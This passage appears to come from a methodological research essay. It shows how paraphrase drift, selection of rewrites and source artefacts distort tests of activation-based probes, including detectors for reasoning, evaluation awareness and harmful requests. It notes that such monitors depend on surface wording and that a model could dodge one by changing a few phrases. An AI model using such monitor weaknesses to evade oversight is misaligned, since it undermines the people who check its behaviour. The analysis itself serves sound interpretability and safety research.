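How much averaging dilutes a concept depends on where in the text the concept appears. Sadeghi and Becker compared averaging over tokens with using the last token alone. Averaging slightly lowered AUROC for truthfulness in all three of their models, by 0.007 to 0.016. It made no significant difference for sentiment, and they suggest this may be because sentiment appears throughout a review. Adding sentences doesn't dilute a concept if every added sentence also expresses it. Sarcasm often depends on one phrase, so added text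 probably dilutes it more.

The other ways of reducing a text to one score also have drawbacks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that averaging dilutes signals confined to a few tokens, while taking the maximum strengthens them but is more sensitive to outliers. A longer text is also more likely to contain a stray high score. Kramár and colleagues' running-average detector raised false alarms on 13.55% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for plain averaging.

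Using only the last token avoids explicit averaging but may not remove dilution entirely, because the last token gathers information from the rest of the text through attention. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) treats this process in text embedding models as a weighted average of the text's parts. This is an idealisation, but it suggests that a long text could dilute the last token's activation too.

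Averaging is sometimes more accurate than using the last token. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how often a direction picked the one correct program out of four. On one set of programming tasks, averaging scored 71 to 77% across four models, while the last token scored 48 to 54%. On another set, averaging scored 50 to 64% and the last token 65 to 75%. A researcher may therefore have good reasons to average, but then needs to compare the lengths of the texts before interpreting a fall.

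### When the wording is part of the concept

For some concepts, people disagree about which changes affect the concept and which affect only the wording. The same fall in projection can then be interpreted as the direction's dependence on surface features or as loss of the concept from the text.

Sarcasm already has borderline cases. Ghosh and Muresan list hashtags among the irony markers, which a writer can remove without destroying the irony. But most readers would take one of their examples, the tweet "nice to wake up to cute text. #suck", as sincere without its hashtag.

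*Interpreting Verbal Irony* (2019) argues that irony requires an incongruity between the literal evaluation and its context, and that a hashtag can supply one side of this contrast. Formal prose has no hashtags, so a rewriter aiming for formality would delete "#suck", which probably removes the irony too.

Hyperbole is harder to classify, because removing it can leave a post ironic but less cutting. It seems reasonable to call the removal both a change of style and a loss of sarcasm.

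Reasoning is the more contested case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders. These networks break activations into many components, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature gives a text a score, much as a direction does. Earlier researchers had labelled some features as reasoning features because those features were more active on worked solutions than on other text.

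Ma and colleagues set three conditions in advance for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably more active on reasoning than on other text, not respond to typical reasoning phrases where there is no reasoning, and stay stable when a paraphrase changes the tone or vocabulary but not the logical content.

Ma and colleagues first inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary web text. This measurably raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the remaining features, they had Gemini 3 Pro look for text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and for paraphrased reasoning that did not activate it. It found both, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", which Ma and colleagues classed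 as confounds.

There is a good case for calling a direction surface-dependent if it responds to announcements such as "Let's break this down." A writer can use that phrase without then breaking the problem down, or can work through a problem in a sensible order without announcing it, and the direction would be wrong about both texts. It would also be a poor monitor, because a model could avoid detection by changing a few phrases. And if a researcher may always reply that the deleted words were part of the concept, no rewrite could ever count as evidence against a direction.

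Ma and colleagues add a theoretical reason to expect such features. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few components. When reasoning comes with a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", one component can capture the cue, but the reasoning would need many components because it varies in many ways. Their analysis uses a simplified model and concerns sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't carry over to a difference of means.

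The fall in projection may reflect a real loss of the concept, because writers do part of their planning in words. "First I'll find the roots, then I'll check the sign" is a plan. If a rewriter deletes that sentence as mere framing, the calculation that follows may be unchanged, but the text contains less planning, so a fall in the direction's projection is correct. The argument is weaker for "Let's break this down", which announces a plan without giving one, but a rewriter told to remove planning language may well delete both sentences. Ma and colleagues accept that token-level structure "can be a genuine part of how reasoning is expressed".

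Only part of their evidence depends on this dispute. Someone who regards planning phrases as part of reasoning can discount the paraphrases that removed them. The text without reasoning is harder to discount, because the phrases activated the feature there without any reasoning. Mild weakening is also unlikely to explain the paraphrase results, because a paraphrase counted only if it brought the activation below 5% of the feature's highest value on the original reasoning texts. But the procedure allowed up to ten rounds of attempts, and such a search may select paraphrases that lost some of the reasoning along with the phrases, though the study didn't show that this happened.

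The two sides are using different definitions, and more measurements of the same kind can't settle which is right. Suppose that deleting the explicit plan from a set of solutions lowers their average projection on a planning direction from 6 to 3.5, and that a = 1. Consider two definitions of planning:

- **Planning as structure.** A text contains planning to the extent that its steps follow a sensible order toward a goal, announced or not. Raters give the solutions 6 both times, so Δc = 0 and the whole fall of 2.5 is a surface effect.
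- **Planning as statement.** A text contains planning to the extent that it says what it will do next. Raters give the solutions 6 before and 3.5 after, so a·Δc = −2.5 and the surface effect is zero.

The texts and activations are identical in both cases, so a researcher who chooses between the definitions after seeing the result can defend or reject almost any direction. The researcher therefore has to define the concept beforehand and decide how to treat borderline wording, such as whether hyperbole counts toward sarcasm or an announced plan counts toward planning.

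The intended use is usually the best guide to which definition to choose. A developer who wants to detect plans that a model doesn't announce needs the structural definition. The other definition is enough for someone who only wants to find transcripts in which a model states its plan.

The definition also determines what the rewriter may change. If hyperbole counts as part of sarcasm, the rewriter has to keep it, so the test cannot show whether the direction responds to hyperbole as a matter of style.

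## How does a shift toward typical cases make a direction look independent of surface features?

A false invariance verdict can occur when stronger sarcasm in the rewrites makes up for the informal style they have lost.

### How a fall of 2 becomes a fall of 0.2

Direction B responds to both sarcasm and informal style, with a = 0.6 and b = 2. A researcher uses it to separate informal sarcastic posts, whose average strength is 6, from plain formal posts, whose average strength is 1. The average projections are

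- informal sarcastic posts: 0.6 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 5.6
- plain formal posts: 0.6 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0.6

Of the gap of 5, sarcasm contributes 3 and informal style contributes 2, or 40%. A faithful rewrite that made the sarcastic posts formal but kept their sarcasm at a strength of 6 would reveal the effect of style, because their average projection would fall to 3.6.

Suppose instead that the rewriter makes the posts formal and the sarcasm blatant, with an average strength of 9. The new average projection is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, and the identity gives

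observed change in p = 0.6 × (9 − 6) + 2 × (0 − 1) = 1.8 − 2 = −0.2

A researcher who assumes the sarcasm stayed constant will conclude that style accounts for 4% of the gap. If each group has a standard deviation of 2, AUROC is 0.96 both before and after the rewrite, whereas the faithful rewrite would have lowered it to 0.86.

The 3-point gain is an assumption. The closest evidence is from *Reading with Intent*, where the rewriter was instructed to convey an emotion.

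The two effects cancel when the gain in strength equals b/a, which is 3.3 points for direction B. The scale ends at 10, so posts that start at 6 can gain at most 4 points, and drift cannot fully hide a style effect worth more than 4 points. Posts that start at 2 can gain up to 8 points, so tests on subtle posts are more exposed to this error. This is a problem because subtle posts are a natural choice for a demanding test.

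If the gain exceeds b/a, the projection rises. A researcher who was worried only about a fall may take the rise as a sign of robustness.

The same rewrites make a sound direction look bad. The projection onto direction A, with a = 1 and b = 0, would rise from 6 to 9, a change equal to 60% of its original gap. A researcher who prefers the direction whose projections change least would choose B over A, even though only B depends on style.

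A stable average can also hide large changes in individual posts. Suppose that half of the sarcastic posts have a strength of 4, the other half have a strength of 8, and the rewriter brings them all to 9. The projections of the milder posts rise from 4.4 to 5.4, while those of the stronger posts fall from 6.8 to 5.4. The average falls by only 0.2.

### Typical sarcasm need not be strong sarcasm

The example treats textbook sarcasm as stronger sarcasm. That is often plausible, but typicality and strength are different properties.

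Most people would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), defined a category's prototypes as the cases people judge to be its clearest members. Rosch called the idea of a single prototype for an everyday category a "convenient grammatical fiction", because the evidence consists only of judgments of how clear each case is.

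To study what makes an example typical, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items from six categories, including furniture and weapons. An item scored higher if it shared its attributes with many other members of its category. Items with high scores tended to be those that other people had rated as typical. Chairs and guns were at the top of those ratings, and telephones and screwdrivers were at the bottom. In further experiments, typical items also had the least in common with contrasting categories.

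A typical example resembles the rest of its category and need not be extreme. Rosch notes that when an attribute can be measured, such as size, prototypical members lie near the average. By that logic, typical sarcasm would be moderately strong. In other categories, the best examples are extreme, as with diet foods that have hardly any calories. It isn't obvious which pattern sarcasm follows.

The properties don't always occur together, as two invented posts show. "Oh great, another Monday" is typical but mild. "The council has thanked the contractor for the bridge, which was open for most of Tuesday" is more cutting, yet it has no exclamation, exaggeration or emotional word. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) mentions such cues, including slight changes in word choice and the absence of expected emotional markers.

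A rewriter might turn the second post into "What a truly magnificent bridge," which is more typical sarcasm but arguably weaker. If the original post was informal, losing that style and weakening the sarcasm would both lower the post's projection on direction B, so the test would exaggerate the direction's dependence on style. A shift toward typical cases hides that dependence only if it also strengthens the sarcasm, makes the posts more alike, or adds wording that the direction responds to.

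People may also disagree about which examples are typical. Rosch reported overwhelming agreement, but much of that research concerned concrete objects. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) cites later work that found low agreement, and suggests that people's understanding varies more for social and abstract concepts. Sarcasm is probably one of these concepts, so a rewriter's idea of a textbook case may not match every reader's.

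### When the rewrites become more alike

AUROC also depends on how widely the projections spread. If the sarcastic posts have a standard deviation of σ₁ and the plain ones σ₀, the earlier formula becomes

AUROC = Φ(gap / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Typical examples have more attributes in common, so a rewriter that replaces varied sarcasm with textbook sarcasm may also narrow the spread. Suppose that the standard deviation of the sarcastic posts drops from 2 to 1.5, while that of the plain posts stays at 2. The denominator then falls from 2.83 to 2.5:

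| Sarcastic posts | Strength | Average projection | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, informal | 6 | 5.6 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Formal, faithful | 6 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Formal, more alike | 6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Formal, more sarcastic | 9 | 5.4 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Formal, more sarcastic and more alike | 9 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.97 |

In the last row, direction B separates the posts slightly better without the informal style than with it. A researcher could easily take this as strong evidence that the direction ignores style.

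If the strength stays at 6, a narrower spread hides much less of the drop in projection. It raises AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.88. Even if every sarcastic post had the same projection, AUROC would reach only 0.93, because the plain posts keep their original spread. If the researcher also has the plain posts rewritten and the standard deviation drops to 1.2 in both groups, AUROC returns to 0.96 although the gap is only 3. The average projection of the sarcastic posts would still fall by the full 2, so the researcher would make this mistake only by looking at AUROC alone.

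Rewriting can remove differences between texts. When Sourati and colleagues applied classifiers of authors' traits to rewritten texts, the classifiers tended to favour one answer, such as "older" whatever the author's age. However, the study examined differences between authors, not between kinds of sarcasm, and it did not measure the spread of projections.

### A questionnaire whose contrast rose after paraphrasing

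A study of questionnaires provides a case in which groups of texts became easier to tell apart after paraphrasing. Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, wanted to know how much the wording of questions reveals about which ones measure the same construct, meaning an underlying quality such as job satisfaction. They turned each question into an embedding and calculated

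contrast = (average similarity within constructs − average similarity between constructs) / standard deviation of the similarities

Qwen3.5 9B then wrote 30 paraphrases of each question, with instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid the questionnaire's stock phrases. Feng and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the 30 paraphrases and calculated the contrast again:

| Questionnaire | Contrast after paraphrasing, as a share of the original |
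|---|---|
| Industrial parks, 38 questions | 83.7% |
| US federal employees, 28 questions | 107.1% |
| Vocational interests, 48 questions | 126.6% |

The industrial parks questionnaire covers nine constructs, and the share varied between them from 23.9% to 135.1%. Three of the nine exceeded 100%.

Drift toward typical cases could raise the contrast. If the paraphraser replaced unusual questions with textbook statements of their construct, the questions within a construct would become more alike. They would probably also become less like the questions for other constructs, as Rosch and Mervis's results suggest. But several other explanations would leave the meaning of the questions unchanged:

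- Feng and colleagues think that paraphrasing most likely removed superficial overlap between constructs and left the content specific to each. This is reasonable for single constructs, but it fits the industrial parks questionnaire less well as a whole. Deleting the words that occurred in at least half of its questions reduced the contrast to 85.1%.
- Averaging 30 versions of a question cancels out many accidents of wording, which remain in the embedding of a single original. The contrast could therefore rise even if every paraphrase were faithful.
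- The formula divides by the standard deviation, so the contrast can rise while the difference between the averages shrinks. For example, a difference of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives a contrast of 1.0, while 0.09 with 0.07 gives 1.3.
- In the industrial parks questionnaire, each construct has only four or five questions. The one that reached 135.1% has five, which make just ten pairs, so one unusual question could have a large effect.

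One result counts against textbook drift in the industrial parks questionnaire. Feng and colleagues also had an algorithm group the questions by similarity, and scored how well its groups matched the intended constructs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If paraphrasing had moved the questions toward textbook versions of the constructs, they should have been easier to group, but agreement fell from 0.140 to 0.089.

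The study therefore shows that a contrast between groups can rise after paraphrasing, but not that drift caused the rise. It also used embeddings from a separate model, so it gives no direct evidence about projections on an activation direction.

### One surface cue replaces another

A typical version of a concept may come with stock phrases. Suppose that direction B also responds to phrases such as "Oh, how wonderful", so that

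p = 0.6c + 2s + 1.8k

where k is 1 if the post contains such a phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The original posts contain none. The rewriter makes them formal, adds a stock phrase to each and leaves the sarcasm at 6. The new average projection is 0.6 × 6 + 1.8 = 5.4.

The result is the same as in the first example, even though the strength of the sarcasm has not changed. The direction appears independent of two surface features that it in fact depends on. The added phrase falls under "the effect of any other change" in the identity, so ratings of sarcasm before and after the rewrite would not reveal the problem.

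There is some evidence that models associate sarcasm with cues of this kind, such as the "Oh" and "Wow" in ChatGPT's sarcastic tweets. According to *Commander-GPT* (2025), some methods that use language models to detect sarcasm were biased toward treating hashtags as a sign of it.

In the clearest experiment, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026, *When Models Hear What They Expect*) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, which process both text and sound, on sarcasm in Mandarin and English. Adding the audio increased false alarms and did not help the models find more of the real sarcasm. The errors clustered on raised pitch and irregular pauses, which are not the cues that mark sarcasm in either language. When the researchers altered only pitch and pauses, the false alarm rate was as high as 60%.

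These models' stereotype of sarcasm differed from real sarcasm. Chen and colleagues studied the models' answers, not their activations, so applying this to directions is speculative. But if a rewriter and the model under test have learned the same stereotype, the rewriter will tend to add exactly the cues the direction responds to. The risk is probably greatest when the researcher built the direction from model-written examples, because the stock phrases in them may have influenced the direction.

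### Why a stable result attracts less suspicion

A large fall in projection counts against the direction, so a researcher who believes in it has a reason to reread the rewrites and look for another explanation. A stable projection is usually the result they hoped for, and it doesn't seem to need explaining.

Typical rewrites may also look like better data. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), people agreed about whether highly typical items belonged to a category. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, and often changed their answers between sessions. If the same holds for sarcasm, reviewers will agree more readily about blatant rewrites than about subtle originals, so a filter that requires agreement will keep the blatant ones more often.

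*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports on a detector trained on a model's activations to separate correct from incorrect answers, then tested on answers with openings such as "Simply put" or "To be precise". Its AUROC on new questions was 0.926, a drop of 7.2%. The paper describes this result as "confirming detection of correctness rather than style". Drift is not a concern here because the openings left the answers themselves intact. But they barely changed the style, so the result is weak evidence about larger changes. A larger change in style usually requires a rewriter, which brings back the risk of drift.

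A non-significant test result can make a claim of invariance look stronger than it is. The data are compatible with no change, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. Suppose a researcher tests direction B on eight faithful rewrites and measures an average fall of 2, which is the true value. If the changes in individual posts have a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1. The result is not significant, although the fall is 40% of the original gap.

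Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, warn against this mistake, pointing out that overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two conditions are equal. They trained detectors of correct medical answers on textbook-style questions and tested them on rewrites in other styles. For one model, Gemma-2-2B, AUROC was 0.733 on textbook questions (confidence interval 0.67 to 0.79) and 0.740 on rewrites in the style of a patient (0.68 to 0.79). These intervals are wide enough that the detector's performance could still differ between the two styles.

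A slight rise in AUROC can also come from overlap with the detector's training data. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the new versions for 100 of the questions, the detector for Llama-3-8B scored 0.770 on textbook questions and between 0.778 and 0.788 on the other styles. But the other styles included rewrites of questions from the detector's training set. On questions with no version in the training set, its average score fell by 0.012.

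Drift can make even a very precise test misleading. Suppose the researcher tests direction B on 10,000 rewrites whose average strength has risen from 6 to 9. With the same standard deviation of 2.5, the 95% confidence interval for the average fall in projection runs from 0.15 to 0.25, far from the true surface effect of 2. Even an equivalence test, which checks whether a change is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, would pass with a margin of 0.5. The test would correctly show that the projections barely changed, but because the sarcasm changed as well, the result is not an estimate of b.

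## Which published verdicts are open to these errors?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 combine rewritten texts with detectors built on a model's activations. Their verdicts are open to errors from changes of meaning because the checks they report do not rule such errors out, but the verdicts may still be correct. None of the four papers reports graded ratings of the concept before and after the rewrite, so the size of any change in meaning is unknown. Three also have some evidence that does not depend on the rewrites.

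### Reasoning features that stop responding after a paraphrase

Ma and colleagues found no genuine reasoning feature among the 248 sparse-autoencoder features that went through the full procedure in their main experiments. They got the same result for 117 features from three other models.

Ma and colleagues selected the 248 features in stages. For each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary text, with every text cut to 64 tokens. They then set aside the features that responded to a few inserted words and passed up to 20 of the rest from each combination to Gemini 3 Pro.

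In each round, Gemini wrote five paraphrases of reasoning texts that strongly activated the feature and five texts that contained no reasoning. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini was instructed to preserve the content and the reasoning, but a paraphrase's success depended on its activation. The paper describes no separate rating of whether the paraphrases preserved the reasoning.

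An appendix gives three successful paraphrases for each of 20 features from one of the combinations, and they vary in what they keep. In one original for feature 491, the writer plans to consider where ethical issues arise in AI development, starting with the training data. The paraphrase on that topic drops the plan and states a conclusion, that ethical risks "are most prominent in the data collection phase". Two of the three paraphrases for feature 1123 have the same fault. In one, a passage about how the writer approached a question about AI research became a statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly. These omissions matter because the plan may be most of the reasoning in a 64-token excerpt.

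Other paraphrases keep the steps:

- For feature 14872, a paraphrase divides 17 candies between two children and arrives at 8 each with 1 left over.
- For feature 4010, a paraphrase adds 2 marbles to 7 and gets 9.
- For feature 444, a paraphrase about subtracting 27 from 100 keeps even the first-person planning. The writer notes the zeros, decides to borrow, and sets out the columns before subtracting.

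The last of these contains reasoning under either meaning of planning, a sensible order of steps or an explicit statement of what comes next, yet the feature still hardly responded. Drift in meaning is therefore a poor explanation for that result, though it is a plausible one for feature 491.

### Selecting rewrites by their activation

When a study keeps only the paraphrases that lower activation, it selects for drift, even if the rewriter has no tendency to weaken the concept. Direction A from the sarcasm example responds to sarcasm and not to style (a = 1, b = 0). Suppose a rewriter's paraphrases are faithful on average, but their sarcasm varies around the original strength with a standard deviation of 1 point. Other influences, such as topic words, add the same amount of variation to the projection.

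If the researcher keeps whichever of five paraphrases has the lowest projection, that projection will on average be 1.6 below the original's. With fifty paraphrases, it will on average be 3.2 below. Half of each drop comes from drift in meaning, so the selected paraphrase loses an average of 0.8 points of sarcasm in the first case and 1.6 in the second, although the average paraphrase loses none.

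More generally, suppose that drift, style and noise vary independently between paraphrases, each following a bell curve, with standard deviations σ_c, σ_s and σ. The share of the selected fall that comes from drift is then

a²σ_c² / (a²σ_c² + b²σ_s² + σ²)

This share is zero for a direction that ignores the concept and grows as the direction follows the concept more closely. Selection therefore distorts verdicts most for sound directions, which the search is not supposed to reject.

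Ma and colleagues report the number of search rounds for 153 features. Of these, 31% needed one round and another 44% needed two. A search that ended after one round had found at least three successes among five paraphrases, so the successes were not rare accidents. For those features, selection can explain only a small part of the result. Either the features do depend on wording, or Gemini dropped some of the reasoning from most of its paraphrases. Selection is a more serious worry for the quarter of features that needed three or more rounds.

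The strict cutoff, a fall below 5% of the feature's highest original value, offers less protection than it seems to. Unlike a plain projection, a feature in a sparse autoencoder is set to zero whenever its input falls below a threshold. If the input is 12 on the strongest text and the threshold is 6, the feature's activation might be 6, and halving the input would bring it to 0. A paraphrase that removed half of the reasoning could therefore pass the cutoff.

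### What remains without the paraphrases

Ma and colleagues require a genuine feature to meet three conditions, so failing one disqualifies it. Two of their tests need no paraphrases of reasoning, which is their best defence against these errors.

One of these is inserting a few words into ordinary text. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, this raised the average activation of the 100 candidates from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 they reached on real reasoning. It involved no rewriter, so drift cannot explain the increase. The effect was large by the usual statistical convention for 23 to 66% of candidates, depending on the combination. This is good evidence that many so-called reasoning features respond to individual words. But it cannot support the verdict on the 248, because those are the features that did not respond to inserted words.

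The independent evidence for the 248 features is the texts that activated them despite containing no reasoning. Some of these texts are convincing, such as a description of a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle, which activated feature 1430, and a scene in which an editor circles a sentence in red, which activated feature 444. Others are doubtful. In one text for feature 14872, someone works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which many readers would call reasoning.

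Gemini's texts that were meant to contain no reasoning had to activate the feature above 50% of its maximum, which introduces a separate bias. If a feature does respond to reasoning, the texts most likely to pass are those in which Gemini failed to leave reasoning out. The bookshelf text may be an example.

The evidence that these features respond to wording is strong, and it is enough for the verdict under the three conditions. The stronger claim, that the features do not follow reasoning at all, relies much more on the paraphrases. Ma and colleagues do not insist on that claim and leave open the possibility that some features mix a verbal cue with aspects of reasoning.

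*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, avoided the selection by fixing its features and their cutoffs before making any rewrites. It used a feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking. The rewrites removed cue words like "wait" but kept the reasoning. Two autoencoders trained on single tokens detected backtracking in under 5% of these passages. One trained on the average activation of longer stretches of text detected it in 66%.

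If all three features were tested on the same rewrites, as the design suggests, the backtracking cannot have disappeared from most of those rewrites. The token-level features missed it because the cue words were gone, unless the more successful feature was responding to something else that accompanies backtracking. The experiment used a different model and different autoencoders, so it supports Ma and colleagues' general point but not their verdict on any particular feature.

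### User queries that become test questions

A rewrite can also do more than weaken or strengthen a concept. It can turn an example of one class into an example of the other, and Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness is open to this problem. Devbunova arranged texts in a two-by-two design, with evaluation or ordinary use on one axis and benchmark or casual format on the other. The table gives the share of each group that two detectors classed as evaluation, using activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

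| Intended label and format | Source | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | Published benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, GSM8K) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | ShareGPT queries, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | ShareGPT queries | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Evaluation, casual format | First turns of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |

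ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. MuTual is a test of reasoning about dialogue. The original detector learned only from the benchmark questions and the casual user queries, so format and purpose always varied together in its training data. Devbunova concluded from the 94.5% that the detector tracks format.

As precautions, Devbunova matched the two training groups for length and filtered out queries unsuited to a benchmark format before rewriting. DeepSeek was instructed to preserve the intent of the task and avoid explicitly mentioning evaluation. For the multiple-choice version, it was also instructed to give exactly four options with no sign of which was correct.

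That last requirement may change what kind of text it is. Suppose a user asks how to keep basil alive indoors. A faithful multiple-choice version might begin "Which of the following matters most when growing basil indoors?" and list light, soil, pot size and humidity. The topic is the same, but most people who saw only the new text would take it for a quiz question, because someone who wants help with a plant doesn't usually list four possible answers and ask for the right one.

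Devbunova defines evaluation by intent. By that definition the basil question is still ordinary use, because a real user's request is behind it. But a detector receives only the activations the text produces. If "evaluation" means a text that reads like a test item, DeepSeek's rewrites changed both the concept and the format, and we can't tell from the 94.5% which one the detector responded to.

The MuTual texts have the opposite weakness. In the original test, a model chooses the best continuation of a dialogue. Devbunova kept only the first turn, which removes the task and leaves the opening line of an everyday conversation. Devbunova calls this group an approximation. Such a line seems to contain nothing that could reveal an evaluation, so the original detector's 0% may be correct for this text. Both apparent failures could therefore be correct results for a different question.

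Removing leaked answers from the multiple-choice rewrites raised the share classed as evaluations from 55–70% to 94–95%, which also fits either interpretation. Devbunova takes the rise as evidence that the answers had been suppressing the effect of format. But a question that comes with its answer is a worse test question, so removing the answer may have made the text more of an evaluation. Either way, an unplanned change in the rewrites can shift the result by 25 points or more.

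The detector classed about 0% of the rewrites with an academic tone as evaluations, so neither formality alone nor any traces that DeepSeek leaves in everything it writes trigger it. This control cannot separate the effects of a query's structure from those of its purpose, because the instructions required the output to remain a free-form user request, and the rewrites kept both.

The best defence of Devbunova comes from a study that didn't need rewritten text. Noël analysed a standard set of 400 texts that other researchers had used to score evaluation directions. A classifier that only counted words separated evaluation texts from ordinary-use texts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated evaluation, while words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use.

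Noël also rebuilt one published set of directions after randomly reversing the labels within its pairs of training texts, which removes any information about evaluation. The resulting directions still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. A high score on such a set is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents evaluation, whether or not DeepSeek changed the meaning of any text. The dataset and the method for building the direction differ from Devbunova's. Also, counting the word "choices" can't show whether the word is only formatting or part of what makes a text a test.

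Devbunova's verdict applies to detectors trained on benchmarks and chats. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task, style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. Benchmark format should have little influence on such a direction, but explicit words such as "benchmark" might affect it.

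### Did the retrained detector learn the difference?

Devbunova then trained a detector on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. It classed only 7.2% of the benchmark-style user queries as evaluations, and 4.8 to 7.2% at the other reported layers. Devbunova takes this as evidence that the detector had learned to recognise the context.

Traces of the source or the rewriter could produce the same numbers. Among the texts in benchmark format, every evaluation item came from a published benchmark and every user item from DeepSeek. Among the casual texts, every evaluation item came from MuTual and every user item from ShareGPT. A detector could therefore separate evaluation items from user items by identifying the four sources, without detecting evaluation itself. The test would not reveal this, because Devbunova trained on a random 80% of the pool and tested on the remaining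 20%. Unless the split kept each query together with its rewrite, the detector could also have been trained on one version and tested on the other.

Two results suggest that the retrained detector relied partly on recognizing where prompts came from. It classed all of the MuTual lines as evaluations, although the opening line of a conversation gives little sign of being a test. It also classed all 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use. These were the only evaluation prompts from sources it had not seen in training. However, they are phrased as requests from malicious users and don't look like tests, which could also explain the result.

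The academic-tone control does not help here, because Devbunova reports it only for the original detector. DeepSeek also did not rewrite any of the genuine benchmark questions, so the design does not separate DeepSeek's style from the label. The 7.2% shows that a linear detector can find some difference between the groups once format is balanced, but it is weak evidence that the difference is evaluation.

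### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used rewrites that were meant to change a request's meaning rather than preserve it. They trained detectors to separate malicious requests from harmless ones using the activation at the last token. The detectors were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o "clean" the malicious requests by replacing dangerous terms with innocent ones. In the paper's example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread".

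Cleaning should remove the harm while leaving the wording almost the same, so a sound detector should class the cleaned requests as harmless. Across three models, four sets of malicious requests and two of harmless ones, the detectors did so for only 8 to 37% of the cleaned requests. Wang and colleagues concluded that the detectors rely on superficial patterns.

The risk in this design is that cleaning removes only part of the concept. Suppose that a sound detector responds only to harm, with a = 1, and flags any text with a projection above 4.5. The malicious requests have a harm strength of 9, and cleaning reduces it to 5, so the detector correctly flags them all. A researcher who assumes that the harm fell to 0 will expect the projection to fall by 9, observe a fall of 4, and conclude that the detector is less than half as sensitive to harm as it really is. This is the same false surface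 verdict that weakening causes when the rewriter should have kept the concept, but here it results from too little weakening.

GPT-4o's instructions make it plausible that some harmful meaning remains after rewriting. It had to replace the dangerous terms while preserving "the original structure and meaning", which is contradictory if the meaning is what makes the request harmful. It also had to choose substitutes that sound or look like the originals, as in one example that turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A request with several incriminating parts may need more than one substitution. If "a guide to stealing packages without getting caught" became "a guide to stacking packages without getting caught", the phrase "without getting caught" would still suggest wrongdoing.

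Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were malicious, and the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 99.8% of the originals from two of the malicious sets. Wang and colleagues do not report asking the same question about the cleaned requests, though the answers would have given a rough idea of how much harm remained.

Still, the detectors flagged at least 63% of the cleaned requests in every condition, so leftover harm would have to be very common to explain the whole result. That seems unlikely for one-line requests that are dangerous because of a single noun.

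A further experiment also gives some evidence against leftover harm. GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests from AdvBench and HarmBench in different sentence patterns, with instructions to keep their meaning. Accuracy rose from between 21 and 37% to between 82.7 and 100%. If the cleaned requests had still been harmful and the paraphrases had preserved the harm, a sound detector would have kept flagging them. But the paraphrasing may have weakened any harm that remained. A model may well replace an odd phrase like "lauder clothes" with something ordinary, and rephrasing sharply lowered toxicity in Perez and colleagues' chains. For leftover harm to explain both results, GPT-4o would have had to leave it in most requests the first time and remove it from most of them the second time. That is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that the detectors responded to the sentence patterns.

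Three other results do not involve these rewrites:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier based on words and short phrases usually reached an accuracy above 95% on the same datasets. Wording is therefore enough to separate them, although this does not show that the activation detectors use it.
- **Trigger words.** The detectors flagged 40 to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. These questions are harmless by design, so incomplete removal is not a concern.
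- **New datasets.** Detectors trained on one source of malicious requests flagged between 0 and 43.4% of the malicious requests from two others.

A badly placed cutoff probably does not fully explain the last result, although Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the cutoff, and not AUROC. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the detector flagged the harmless requests in Dolly, a general instruction dataset, more often than the malicious ones in HarmBench. For Gemma-3-27B with one of the training sets, it flagged 20.8% of the Dolly requests and 16.5% of the HarmBench requests. A detector that reliably scored harmful requests above harmless ones would not flag the harmless ones more often at any cutoff.

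These results make the general verdict fairly secure. The more specific claim that the detectors learned patterns of instruction is less secure, because it comes from the cleaned texts and their paraphrases. The XSTest result shows dependence on vocabulary, which is a different surface feature.

### A detector that chooses the rewrites

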